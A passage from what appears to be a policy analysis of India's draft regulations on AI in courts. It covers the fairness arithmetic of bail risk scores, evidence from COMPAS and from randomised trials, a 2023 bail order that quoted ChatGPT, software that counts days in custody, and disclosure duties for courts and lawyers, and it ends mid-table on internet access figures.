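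Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this conflict follows from arithmetic. Write *p* for the share of a group who would abscond (the base rate), *s* for the share of absconders the tool catches, and *v* for the share of flags that are right. The share of other people whom the tool wrongly flags is then

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*.

If two groups have different values of *p* and the same *s* and *v*, the share of wrong flags has to differ.

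Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give a probability instead of a flag. Suppose the probabilities are accurate on average, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% abscond. The scores in each group then add up to the number of people who abscond, which is 100 in the first group. If those 100 people have an average score of 50%, their scores add up to 50. The other 50 is spread over the 900 people who would return, so their average score is 5.6%. In the second group, the same calculation leaves 100 to spread over 800 people, an average of 12.5%. The conflict disappears only if both groups have the same base rate or the tool predicts perfectly.

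Removing caste or religion from the inputs would not solve this. The proofs don't depend on which facts the tool uses, and a postcode or surname can stand in for a missing category. The reason the base rates differ also matters. If people in the second group live four hours from the courthouse and lose a day's wages at every hearing, they will miss more dates, and the tool will score them as higher risk because they are poor.

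Rare events are even harder to predict. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calculates that if 3% of released people commit a violent crime, a tool must be 32 times as likely to flag those people as to flag anyone else for half its flags to be right. For existing tools, the factor is between two and six. At a factor of four, about one flag in nine is right, so courts that detained everyone flagged for violence would lock up about nine people to prevent one violent crime, even assuming that detention always prevents it.

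### COMPAS and the Loomis case

The dispute over fairness became famous in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that Northpointe sold to American courts. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that these scores were about equally reliable for both groups, since roughly 60% of Black and white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended.

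Both were right. In the data, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended, and when the rates differ that much, a tool whose scores are equally reliable for both groups will usually make unequal errors. A judge cares more that a high score means the same thing for everyone, while a defendant who would not have reoffended cares more about not receiving one.

The recorded base rates may also be misleading, because police find more crime where they look for it. In Pollanen's reanalysis of 4,743 people from the same data, Black defendants had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants but were wrongly flagged for violence at 2.9 times the rate. He offers a simplified model in which heavier policing produces such a gap. Two groups have the same 3% rate of violent crime, but harmless people in the more heavily policed group are more likely to have an arrest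 or a pending case on file. About 64% of the tool's flags are correct in the less policed group, compared with 11% in the more heavily policed one. The model's figures are illustrative, and the Florida data alone can't show that policing caused the gap.

COMPAS was also at issue in the best-known judgment on risk scores, *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the trial judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the company kept its method secret, the score described groups and not him, and the tool took gender into account.

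The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It also ordered that reports carry written warnings, including that the method was secret and that some studies had raised concerns about how it scored minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The compromise was weak. A judge who is warned that a score may be unreliable still doesn't know how much to discount it, and Loomis could correct a wrong fact about himself but couldn't argue that the formula gave the fact too much weight. Regulation 20(1)(e) of the Supreme Court of India's draft bans opaque or unexplainable AI wherever it may materially affect someone's liberty, so a secret formula would be illegal even if the draft permitted risk scores. The PSA, whose points are public, would satisfy that clause but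 violate the draft's separate bans on scoring people and on predicting their conduct.

### What happened when judges received scores

The most encouraging result for risk scores comes from a simulation. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors trained a machine learning model on New York City bail decisions from 2008 to 2013. Under state law, judges were to consider only whether the defendant would return to court, so the judges and the model had the same task. The city assigned cases more or less at random to strict and lenient judges, which allowed the researchers to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

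They found that if the model had chosen whom to release, the city could have had up to 24.7% fewer missed court dates while jailing the same number of people. Or it could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no change in missed dates, while also reducing racial disparities. Judges put too much weight on the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people whose latest charge was minor and to jail low-risk people whose latest charge was serious.

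These are large gains, but no court handed its decisions to the model. Courts give scores to judges as advice, and the results have been much weaker. Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in 2011. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson compared bail decisions before and after the reform and found that judges set bail quite differently at first, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly. Missed court dates and new crimes also rose. Over the following years, the judges gradually returned to their old habits. In Virginia, judges who received risk scores for sentencing also relied on them less over time, according to a study discussed in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026).

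A comparison of years can't separate the effect of a score from everything else that changed, but Dane County in Wisconsin ran a randomised trial. Between mid-2017 and the end of 2019, the court official who decided on bail received the PSA in a random half of hearings. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. The scores changed decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% were released without payment when the official saw the score and 58% when the official didn't. But new crime hardly differed, at 28% of cases with the score and 27% without. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't change significantly.

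Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The PSA did a poor job of separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, where people with very different scores missed court at similar rates. The kind of bail also seemed to make little difference, since they estimate that it would change the behavior of only about 5% of those arrested. If so, even perfect predictions could have improved outcomes only slightly.

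Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used 1,891 cases from the same trial to estimate how the PSA would have done if it had decided alone. It would have done worse than the judge, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble. A language model also did worse than the judge. Today's models are much stronger and might extract more from a police report, but they would still lack data on what the people whom judges jailed would have done if released.

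A newer trial in four Utah counties is more favourable to scores. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests. Judges decided from papers alone, with no hearing or lawyers, and saw the PSA in a random half of the cases. They were much stricter than the tool. Of the people for whom it recommended release without payment, judges released only 20% when they had not seen the PSA and 28% when they had. Across all cases, release without payment rose from about 18% without the PSA to 24% with it. The published tables imply that about 16% of people in the group without the PSA and 17% in the group with it committed a new offence or faced arrest for one within two years, a difference small enough to be chance.

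Concern for liberty is therefore a reason to favour scores. If Indian magistrates are as strict as Siddhu suggests, a tool that keeps recommending release might get people released sooner with little or no more crime. But the Utah trial can't show that the prediction itself helped. Requiring judges to give a specific reason on a form whenever they refuse release might have had the same effect. India could try that without scoring anyone, and it would suit a legal system in which bail is supposed to be the rule.

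Imai and colleagues also criticise risk scores for estimating what a person will do after release but not whether detention or cash bail would change it. A woman who misses court because she forgets the date has a high score, though a text message might be all she needs. In New York City, text reminders cut missed appearances by about a fifth among people with summonses for minor offences. An Indian court could send reminders to everyone on bail cheaply and without scoring anyone.

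### Judges already predict

Opponents of risk scores usually start with individual justice. If a young man missed a court date because he was in hospital, the score adds the same two points as it would if he had hidden from the police, because the points reflect only the average behaviour of people who missed a date. A judge can ask him what happened, and he can respond to her reasons. If she thinks he will flee because he has no fixed address, he can show her a rental agreement. If he is given a score of 5 out of 6, he can correct the inputs, but he can hardly dispute how thousands of other people behaved.

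Bias in the data is probably the most serious concern in India. The colonial government labelled whole communities "criminal tribes", and after independence several states passed habitual-offender laws that police used against many of the same people. Chandrachud's Supreme Court judgment in *Sukanya Shantha v. Union of India* (2024) struck down caste discrimination in prison manuals and directed police not to arrest members of these communities arbitrarily. A scoring model trained on decades of arrest records would carry bias against these communities into new bail decisions, even if nobody mentioned caste.

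These are good arguments, but much of the case against scores also applies to judges. A judge who denies bail because the accused is a flight risk has made a prediction. She too relies on what people in similar situations have done, which she has learned from the same courts and police files. The fairness proofs apply to her as well, because they hold whether a machine or a person makes the prediction. Pollanen says the same of his limit on predicting rare violence.

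It is also unclear whether judges consider each person as fully as the argument assumes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a bail experiment in which a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examines whether simple rules can capture the decisions of American bail judges, and how consistently the judges follow them. A judge's rule of thumb is harder to examine than a published formula. A researcher can enter the same case into a program twice, once with a Brahmin surname and once with a Dalit one, and compare the results, but can't repeat the test on a judge who has already seen the file.

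The objection shows that prediction can't be wrong in itself unless Indian bail law is wrong too, but it is a much weaker reason to adopt scores. Outcomes have barely changed in the trials so far, although a court that replaces a poor human prediction with a tool's advice should expect better decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a study of 62 judges in which a minority outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they made better use of details in the case reports. The main finding in favour of scores, the New York simulation, required hundreds of thousands of cases, reliable records of missed hearings and judges who could lawfully consider only one question. Indian bail courts have, at best, the number of cases.

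Courts could also improve judges' predictions without scoring the accused. A magistrate rarely learns what happened to the people she released. The registry could use ordinary record-keeping, without AI, to tell her each year how many of them came to court and how that compares with other magistrates in the district. A magistrate who refuses bail to nearly everyone might discover that her colleagues release twice as many people and that almost all of those people return to court.

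### What the draft bans

Regulation 3(zg) of the Supreme Court of India's draft defines risk scoring as using AI to give an individual a numerical or categorical score, presented as an estimate of the probability of some future behaviour, such as offending, reoffending or failing to appear in court. The definition therefore covers a label such as "high risk" as well as a figure such as "72%". Regulation 20(1)(d) bans such scores "for any purpose in Court processes", so the ban also covers cases in which nobody's liberty is at stake, such as a dispute over whether a tenant will pay the rent. Regulation 20(1)(f) also bans using AI to predict, profile or infer how an accused person will behave, with or without a score.

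No authority may relax these bans, so a court couldn't run even a pilot project, which is a real drawback if a much better tool appears. But Regulation 57 requires the Supreme Court's AI Committee to review the rules periodically, so an open amendment could change the ban. That seems better than a quiet local exemption when the tool can keep a person in jail.

The drafters and Chandrachud would agree on most tools, but their wording leads to different results in a few cases.

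| Use | Draft Regulations | Chandrachud's test |
|---|---|---|
| A program rates an accused person's flight risk from 1 to 6 | Banned | Fails |
| A chatbot writes that he will probably abscond, without a number | Banned as a prediction of conduct | Probably fails |
| A clerk adds up the points for flight risk on a paper form | Apparently allowed, as no machine is involved | Unclear, as the score is not AI-based |
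| Police software rates the accused and the prosecutor quotes the rating | Unclear | Fails if the judge relies on it |
| Software estimates how strongly DNA links him to the crime scene | Not a risk score, as it concerns the past | Fails if taken literally |
| Software counts the days he has spent in custody | Allowed | Passes |

Chandrachud surely didn't mean to exclude DNA evidence, and the draft's wording, which limits the rule to future behaviour, is better. A more serious gap is that the rule doesn't cover scores worked out on paper. A clerk could calculate the PSA by hand, and the result would be just as unreliable and hard to rebut. If the objection is to judging people by the average behaviour of others, the rule should ban the score however it is calculated.

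Scores are most likely to reach an Indian bail hearing through police software. The draft governs AI in the work of courts, not the police. Suppose an investigating officer runs an accused woman's name through a program, gets a rating of "high risk", and includes it in the written objection to bail. The prosecutor would have to declare that the document used AI. Nothing clearly stops the judge from reading the rating and acting on it, although one could argue that quoting it in court amounts to using AI to predict conduct in a court process. The final text should bar judges from considering such scores, regardless of who produced them.

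The list in Regulation 20(1)(d) also fits its own definition poorly. It includes determining the credibility of witnesses, which does not involve predicting future behaviour. It also includes the "evaluation of bail eligibility", which could hinder some useful software that makes no predictions.

### The 2023 ChatGPT bail order

An order from the Punjab and Haryana High Court shows how similar a permitted question and a prohibited one can be. In March 2023 Justice Anoop Chitkara considered a bail application from Jaswinder Singh, known as Jassi. Police accused Singh of joining an attack with sharp weapons in which one man was killed and another lost a finger. According to The Leaflet's *Bail to a person accused of cruel death?*, the judge asked ChatGPT about the law on bail where attackers have acted with cruelty, "to further assess the worldwide view".

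ChatGPT replied that people accused of violent crimes involving cruelty may be considered a danger to the community and a flight risk, and that judges may be less inclined to release them. It added that the presumption of innocence is fundamental and that such defendants may still get bail. The judge refused bail. He wrote that he expressed no opinion on the merits by referring to ChatGPT, and told the trial court to ignore the reference.

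The exchange appears under the heading "Post-Reasoning". A commentary on SCC Online notes that the order had already disposed of the application in eight paragraphs by that point, and questions the need for the chatbot. ChatGPT's answer neither supported the judge's reasoning nor changed his mind. On this reading, it did not influence the result, but an accused man may well doubt that if the order refusing him bail includes a chatbot's views on cruelty.

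The order probably would not violate the draft's ban on risk scoring. ChatGPT gave Jassi no score and apparently had no information about him. It described in general terms what judges consider, which makes the question legal research, though poor research, since "the worldwide view" is not the law of India. The order comes closer to violating Regulation 20(1)(f), but a general remark about how courts treat a class of defendants is hardly a prediction about one of them.

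With only a few words changed, Justice Chitkara's question would have failed this test. If he had described Jassi's record and asked whether such a man would abscond, any answer would have been a prediction of an accused person's conduct, and "high risk" would have been a categorical score. He could have typed this on a phone without leaving a trace in the order, so courts will have to rely on training and on judges being as open as he was.

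The prediction in this case was the judge's own. Jassi had a history of two attempted-murder cases, and the judge held that Jassi had failed to satisfy the court that "if this recidivist is released on bail" he would neither commit crimes nor abscond. The prediction may well have been right. But the judge gave no error rate and no comparison with other people in Jassi's position, and neither Chandrachud's test nor the draft would have required either. A higher court could at least read the judge's reason and reject it.

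### Counting days in custody

Software can help undertrials without predicting what they will do. Under section 479 of the BNSS, a court must release a person on bail once they have spent half the maximum sentence for the alleged offence in custody. The threshold is one-third for someone with no previous conviction (Indian Kanoon, *Section 479(1) in Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, 2023*, 2023). The rule excludes offences punishable with death or life imprisonment, and people with more than one case pending. A judge may also keep a person in custody beyond the halfway point if the judge gives written reasons.

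For example, theft carries up to three years in prison, so an undertrial with no earlier conviction should go free after 12 months in custody, and one with an earlier conviction after 18. To check this, a program needs the date of arrest, the charges, the maximum sentence, any earlier convictions, any other pending cases and any delay the accused caused. It subtracts one date from another and compares the result with a threshold. Two people with the same record and the same days in custody get the same answer, regardless of any prediction about their future behavior.

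A program that counts days served easily passes Chandrachud's second test, because it doesn't estimate a probability. It should also be allowed under the draft, whose ban on evaluating bail eligibility applies to risk scoring. But a cautious registrar who sees "bail eligibility" in a list of absolute prohibitions may well refuse the program. Adding a sentence to the draft saying that the ban doesn't cover calculations of time served would prevent this.

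The program can still make mistakes, particularly if it uses a language model to read the charge sheet. It might overlook a charge that carries life imprisonment, or confuse the accused with a convicted man of the same name. The judge or the prosecutor would probably catch the first mistake, which puts an ineligible person on the list, but an eligible man left off because of the second might never find out. Staff should therefore check everyone the program selects and a sample of those it rejects.

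Such software could find people whom the present system misses. The Daily Excelsior reports that in 2024 the authorities identified only 968 undertrials as eligible under section 479 or its predecessor, about one in every 380, and released 627 of them. Many of the others face charges too serious for the rule or have several cases pending, but the figure seems low for a country where trials last for years. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Reform for freedom* explains that the BNSS already makes the prison superintendent responsible for applying for release, but a superintendent with thousands of prisoners and paper records can easily overlook a date. India has also built similar software for convicts. *NIC Launches 'E-Prison' Software To Process Early Release Of Prisoners* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court closed a case in May 2026 after the government's IT agency developed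 a nationwide system for handling their early release.

Even a correct list doesn't guarantee release. Tyagi (2026) writes in *Mathematics Of Liberty* that section 479 has not relieved overcrowding as its supporters had hoped. Some prisoners stay in jail after a judge has decided that they can safely be released on bail, because they can't meet conditions such as finding a surety, a person who guarantees that they will return to court. Since 2023 the Supreme Court has required prisons to enter the date of each bail order in their software and to alert the legal aid authorities if the prisoner hasn't been released within a week. In November 2026 the court still had to direct Uttar Pradesh to find such prisoners and help them get out, according to IANS's *SC asks UP to ensure release of under-trials granted bail* (2026).

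## Third test: litigants are told when AI is used

A court that uses AI in a case could owe the parties notice that it did so, an explanation of what the AI produced and how the court relied on it, a right to refuse its use (consent), or a chance to contest and correct the output before it affects the result. As Jha reports it, Chandrachud's third test requires only notice. Prokerala uses the word "transparency", which could include explanation but hardly consent.

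| Duty | Chandrachud's test as reported | Draft Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Whenever a court uses AI in the case | When a tool "materially assists", and perhaps always |
| Explanation | Not mentioned | "Where appropriate" |
| Consent | Not mentioned | None |
| Chance to contest | Not mentioned | A special remedy for prohibited uses only |

Notice is useful mainly because people can't ask for the other three without it. It achieves little by itself, and for some uses of AI a court could omit it without harming anyone.

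### The argument from natural justice

Indian courts must hear both sides before they decide, and a party can't answer material that it doesn't know about. Chandrachud applied this rule in *T. Takano v. SEBI* (2022). The securities regulator had accused a company's former managing director over irregularities in its accounts, but would not give him its investigation report. It argued that the report was an internal document on which it had not relied. Chandrachud's judgment held that the regulator had to disclose material relevant to the decision, even if it claimed not to have relied on it, but could withhold parts that affected third parties or the stability of the market.

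Suppose a judge reads a three-page AI summary of a long case file. The summary isn't evidence and neither side wrote it, but it may shape how she sees the whole dispute. Under the reasoning in *Takano*, the parties should see the summary even if she sincerely believes it made no difference.

The same reasoning doesn't support a notice every time a court uses AI. If a program only corrects spelling, the parties have nothing to answer. Judges also read memos from their law clerks and don't normally show them to the lawyers. Natural justice is about what reaches the judge, so a factual claim that neither side has seen is a problem whether a clerk or a chatbot supplied it. The better reason for singling out AI is that its errors tend to be fluent and specific, and a lawyer who knows a program wrote a passage will look for different mistakes.

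Another of Chandrachud's judgments shows that notice alone can be of little use. In 2022 the central government refused to renew the licence of MediaOne, a Malayalam news channel, because the home ministry had denied it security clearance. The government gave its reasons to the court in a sealed envelope. The channel knew the secret material existed but not what it said, so it could not respond. In *Madhyamam Broadcasting v. Union of India* (2023), Chandrachud's bench held that this was unfair and overturned the refusal. A litigant who is told only that "AI assisted the court" has much the same problem, though usually with less at stake.

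### What Regulation 43 requires of courts

Regulation 43(1) of the Supreme Court of India's draft requires courts to inform the parties, "in a timely and accessible manner", when an AI tool "materially assists" in case management, document analysis or judicial administration that may affect the conduct of their proceedings. Regulation 43(2) extends the duty to every permitted use of AI, including research, translation and transcription.

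The court that used the tool would decide whether the help was material, which is roughly the decision that the Supreme Court refused to leave to the regulator in *Takano*. The draft also doesn't define "timely". A disclosure at the end of the final judgment might comply, but by then the parties could correct a mistake only by appealing.

Regulation 43(3) is wider because it requires a declaration of "any Court-initiated AI use in any Court process", whether or not the use is material. If a program checks a new filing and finds nothing wrong, the parties would probably receive no notice under the narrower rule, but the court would have to complete a form under the wider one. It is unclear who would receive the form. The drafters should choose one threshold.

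Courts would declare their use of AI on a form called Annexure II, and parties would use Annexure I, but the published draft ends at Regulation 57 and contains neither form. National Law University, Jodhpur's *Recommendation on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026) objects that the public could not comment properly on forms it hadn't seen. The contents of these forms matter a great deal, because a form with one box marked "AI used" would give bare notice, while a slightly longer one could provide most of what an explanation would. The longer form would need to identify the tool, the document or decision it affected, the person who checked the output, and the date by which a party should report an error.

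The draft goes further than Chandrachud's test on explanation. Regulation 7 requires that people be able to understand how a court's AI works and, "where appropriate", that someone explain it to the parties. The definition of an explainable system also covers explanations given to litigants on request, in terms that need no technical training. But no regulation clearly entitles a litigant to request one. Lawyers also have no power to ask a court which AI tool it used and how it checked it, though a court can demand the same information from them.

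The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association (SCAORA) doubts that such explanations are possible. According to LiveLaw, it argues that modern AI systems can't genuinely explain how they reach their outputs, and that the draft contradicts itself by requiring explainability while allowing opaque systems under closer scrutiny. This is a strong objection to letting an opaque system recommend a criminal sentence. It matters less for most court work, where a litigant usually needs to know only what the judge asked the system, what it answered and how the judge used the answer, all of which the judge can explain.

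SCAORA also questions whether the Supreme Court can impose the rules on the High Courts, since article 145 of the Constitution lets the Supreme Court make rules for its own practice, while the High Courts have their own rule-making powers. A High Court that adopted the rules under its own powers would avoid this problem, but one that only announced a start date for them might face a challenge from a litigant.

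### Certificates from lawyers

The draft places a heavier burden on lawyers. Anyone who uses AI to prepare a pleading, document or piece of evidence must certify that they did so when they file it. The court may then ask which tool they used, how much it helped and what they did to check the output. If the material turns out to be false, the person who filed it can't blame the AI.

SCAORA wants the Supreme Court to drop the certificate and the power to ask questions. Bar and Bench's *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers* reports SCAORA's argument that advocates already answer for every filing under the Advocates Act and the Supreme Court Rules, so a further duty is "unjustified". SCAORA also fears that disclosure could prejudice clients or influence the judge. Instead, it wants advocates to certify that they have personally verified every citation in a special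 leave petition, the request for permission to appeal to the Supreme Court.

The fear of prejudice is reasonable. In February 2026, a bench led by Chief Justice Surya Kant called the use of AI to draft petitions "absolutely uncalled for", according to the Supreme Court Observer. Before that bench, a lawyer who disclosed using AI could be at a disadvantage to a rival who had used the same tool and kept quiet.

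Justice Prathiba M. Singh of the Delhi High Court made a different complaint in August 2026, predicting that the disclosures would all become "templated affidavits" (Thyagarajan, *AI disclosure will make lawyers' lives difficult*). She also thought the opposing party would usually catch invented material anyway. She is probably right about the affidavits, because the draft may count a word processor with a writing assistant as AI, and nearly every filing would then soon need a certificate. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Interim Report and Consultation* (2026), which considers whether court rules in England and Wales should govern lawyers' use of AI, excludes tools that only correct spelling or grammar, transcribe speech or help people with disabilities.

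For citations, SCAORA's certificate is better than the draft's. A judge needs to know whether a precedent exists, and a false one does as much damage when a lawyer copies it from an old petition as when it comes from a chatbot. But the opposing side won't always protect the court from false citations, as Singh assumes it will, because many people in Indian courts have no lawyer and in some hearings only one side appears.

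Evidence needs a stricter rule. If AI sharpened the face in a security camera image or rewrote a witness's statement in better English, a promise to check citations doesn't help the other side, which can't cross-examine properly without knowing what the software changed. The draft requires separate disclosure of synthetic data and of AI output offered as evidence. Those duties should remain even if the general certificate is dropped.

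### The register, consent and the remedy

A litigant who receives a notice naming a translation program will want to know how well the program works. Regulation 37 requires each court to keep a register of its approved tools, with their purposes, suppliers, impact assessments, audit results and recorded incidents. The register would contain the information she needs, but its online publication is subject to data protection, confidentiality and cyber security, so a cautious registry could withhold most of it.

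National Law University, Jodhpur considers the restriction sensible because full details of a system's architecture could help an attacker. That justifies withholding the architecture, but not the tool's name, its purpose or its error rate in the last audit. The restriction wouldn't apply to the annual report that each High Court would also have to publish on its AI systems, audits and incidents, so a litigant might learn from the report what the court had removed from the register. Neither document would help if a judge privately used a chatbot that no committee had approved.

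Nothing in the draft lets a party refuse AI, which seems right for most work. Parties can't refuse the court's typist either, and one party's refusal would delay the other party's case. A prisoner's consent would also be of doubtful value if the choice were between an AI transcript next week and a stenographer in two months. An objection to a particular output is more useful than a general veto. Regulation 42 already requires High Courts to have manual alternatives ready in case a tool fails. They could offer the same alternatives to someone with a good reason to object, such as a witness whose dialect the transcription program keeps getting wrong.

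Regulation 52 lets a party apply to the court for a remedy only if they were harmed by a use of AI that Regulation 20 prohibits. National Law University, Jodhpur gives the example of a translated order that nobody verified. Translation is a permitted use, so a person who relied on the order would have no claim under this regulation. The university also criticises the lack of an appeal and the rule that complaints go to the same court that used the tool. It wants the remedy to cover any violation of the rules, and it wants a higher court to hear complaints about a court's own AI.

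Because of this gap, disclosure would protect the court more than the litigant. Regulation 20 prohibits any "undisclosed" AI system that may materially affect a person's rights. A litigant harmed by a bad software translation of an order can therefore apply under Regulation 52 only if the court did not disclose that it used the software.

She would still have some recourse, because Regulation 53 preserves every other legal remedy, including an appeal, and the proposed Apex Body could hear grievances about AI and recommend action. But it would be much simpler to extend Regulation 52 to cover harm from any AI output that a court failed to check.

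The ban on undisclosed AI would at least preserve some duty to disclose everywhere, since no chief justice could relax it. Under the current draft, a court could argue that an entry in its register was disclosure enough, so the final text should specify that the court must disclose the use of AI to the parties.

### Rules in other countries

England and Wales leave the matter largely to judges. The official guidance, first issued in December 2023, makes judges personally responsible for whatever they publish in their own names, but does not generally require them to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. In 2025 a tax tribunal judge, Christopher McNall, voluntarily added a note to a ruling explaining that he had used AI to summarise the papers, had checked the summaries and had not used it for legal research. He thought the case suitable because he was deciding a procedural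 point on documents alone and did not have to assess any witness's credibility. His note was only a few sentences long, but it was more informative than most notices under the Indian draft are likely to be.

Brazil's National Council of Justice lets judges choose whether to mention that they used generative AI to help draft a decision, but its Resolution 615 of March 2025 requires the court's internal system to record the use automatically for monitoring and possible audit. Kerala's July 2025 policy for its district courts similarly requires courts to record each use of AI and how a person verified the result. National Law University, Jodhpur describes the policy as the first of its kind in India.

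The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. It classes AI as high-risk if it helps judges research and interpret facts or law, but not if it only performs administrative tasks. Once the rules for high-risk AI apply, courts will have to tell people when such a system helps make a decision about them. Anyone the decision seriously harms can also demand a clear explanation of the system's role.

American practice on disclosure is mixed. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*, which surveys foreign guidelines, notes that some guidance in the federal trial court for northern Illinois does not require disclosure.

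India could usefully copy Brazil's automatic record. The draft's register lists tools but not the cases in which courts used them. If an audit found in March that a transcription program had been dropping the word "not" since October, the court would need a list of the affected cases, and notices in individual files would be a poor substitute. The record would take none of the judges' time and could not alarm anyone. But it can't replace notice where a party needs to object before the decision.

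### Disclosure and trust

Chandrachud's speech was partly about public trust in AI, but experimental evidence suggests that telling people that AI was used, without saying more, reduces trust. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how people react to someone who admits to using AI at work, such as a professor who grades with it. People who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than people who did not mention it. Those whom somebody else exposed were trusted even less.

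In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) found that American participants thought proceedings before an AI judge were less fair than those before a human judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision people could interpret.

Neither paper tested the situation the draft mostly concerns, a human judge who gets some help from software, and neither studied Indian litigants. Still, they suggest that a court that only tells litigants it uses AI may lose some of their trust without gaining the benefit of disclosure. An explanation and a chance to respond would probably restore some of that trust.

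The risk of losing trust is not a good reason for secrecy, though. A court that uses an unreliable translation program ought to lose some trust, and it will probably lose more if people find out later from a newspaper.

### A search, a translation and a hearing date

A judge in a contract dispute might use an approved research tool, read the five judgments it finds and rely on two. Chandrachud's test would require her to tell the parties that she used AI. The draft would probably require this too, at least if the tool found the decisive case, while the English guidance would let her decide. Telling them would help very little, since they can read both judgments themselves. If neither lawyer had cited the decisive case, it would help them much more to learn its name before she ruled, so that they could argue about it. She should name it whether she found it with AI or in a library.

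The answer changes if she searches for facts. Suppose she asks what farmland near Nagpur sold for in 2019 and the tool gives her a price. That figure is new material in the case, and the parties need to see it, know where it came from and have time to respond to it.

A family court orders a man to pay his wife 8,000 rupees a month from the date of her application, which she filed 20 months earlier. The Hindi translation has "from the date of this order", so she believes she has no claim to 160,000 rupees in arrears. At the top of the translation is a warning that software produced it and that only the English version is authoritative.

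The notice has made her position worse in one respect, because the court can now reply that it warned her. She can't read the English and has no reason to suspect that particular phrase. An explanation of how the program works wouldn't help her either. It would help her to have the name of the person who compared the two versions, a free check on request, and a rule that time limits don't run against someone who relied on the court's own translation. Chandrachud's requirement that a human verify every translation would help her more than his disclosure requirement.

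A retired teacher has sued the state government over an unpaid pension. A listing program puts her case near the bottom because it finds no government reply on file. The government did reply, but a clerk filed it under the wrong case number. If the court tells her only that AI helped prepare the list, she will wait. But if the list shows "government reply awaited" beside her case, her lawyer can send the registry his copy, and she may get a hearing within days.

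SCAORA cites listing as an administrative task that can substantially affect litigants' rights, and recommends restricting AI even in administrative work that materially influences outcomes. But a program that ranks cases by recorded facts can easily show why each case is ranked where it is, and many registries don't give reasons now. Publishing the ranking rule, showing a reason beside each case and having a person who can correct mistakes would address most of SCAORA's concern while keeping the software.

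### Routine notices and new appeals

The complaint that notices will become routine is largely right if courts follow the widest reading of the test. A new case might pass through a defect checker, a listing program and a generator of summonses before the parties argued anything. With about 24 million filings a year, three notices per case would mean 72 million notices annually, even if only one party to each case received them. Hardly anybody would read them, including the few that mattered. Most would also be too general to help in a particular case, like Wisconsin's warnings after *Loomis*.

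Courts can avoid most of this by separating routine uses from those that add something a party might want to dispute. A permanent statement on the court's website and on every hearing list could cover scheduling, formatting and standard forms. Parties would get an individual notice, with the output attached, only when AI had produced or altered something in their case that the court might rely on, such as a summary, transcript or translated statement. Litigants would get fewer notices than if they were told "whenever AI is used", but they would probably learn more from them.

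The worry about appeals is also partly justified. The Supreme Court ruled in July 2026 that a single invented citation can void an order, so a notice that a judge used AI for research gives the losing side a reason to check the order's citations. Some will appeal on the notice alone. Courts can discourage this by not treating the use of AI as a ground of appeal in itself, and requiring the appellant to identify either an actual error or material that the court should have shown them.

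Early notice could reduce the number of appeals. If the parties receive an AI transcript within a day or two and have a week to correct it, they can fix a wrong word with a phone call. The court could then refuse to hear complaints on appeal about errors that a represented party could easily have raised in that week. It should be more lenient with people without lawyers, who may not have understood the notice. If an appeal succeeds because disclosure exposed a false citation or a missing page of evidence, it takes up the court's time but may correct a wrong result.

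## Fourth test: the technology reaches people without digital access

As Jha reports it, Chandrachud's fourth test is that technology should reach people without digital access. The test doesn't distinguish between the ways people can lack access to justice. They may live far from the courthouse, not know what is happening in their case, not read the language of the order, or have no lawyer. AI can help a great deal with language and somewhat with information, but it can do little about distance. It can explain the law to a litigant, but it can't argue her case before a judge.

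Giving people information about their cases mostly requires good records. Texting someone their next hearing date doesn't take AI, but AI lets people ask questions in their own words, and aloud if they can't read. The Hindustan Times opinion article *India should use AI to declutter its complex, messy legal system* (2026) argues that AI could also help ordinary Indians learn what the law requires and what their rights are before a dispute begins. This may prove to be AI's most valuable use, though courts would have little part in it.

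### Who is offline

The share of women who had ever used the internet rose from 33.3% to 64.3% between 2019–21 and 2023–24, and the share of men rose from 51.2% to 80.5%, according to a summary of the National Family Health Survey from the Consulate General of India, São Paulo (2026). But these figures include anyone who has used the internet even once, including on someone else's phone.

The Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation's *Results of Comprehensive Modular Survey* (2025) better shows who could use an online court service. It covers nearly 35,000 households surveyed between January and March 2025. The figures below are for people aged 15 and over. Those in the smartphone row are the share who own a phone multiplied by the share of those owners who have a smartphone.

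| In the past three months, or at the time of the survey | Rural men | Rural women | Urban men | Urban women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used a mobile phone | 89.5% | 76.3% | 95.0% | 86.8% |
| Used the internet | 72.1% | 57.6% | 85.5% | 74.0% |
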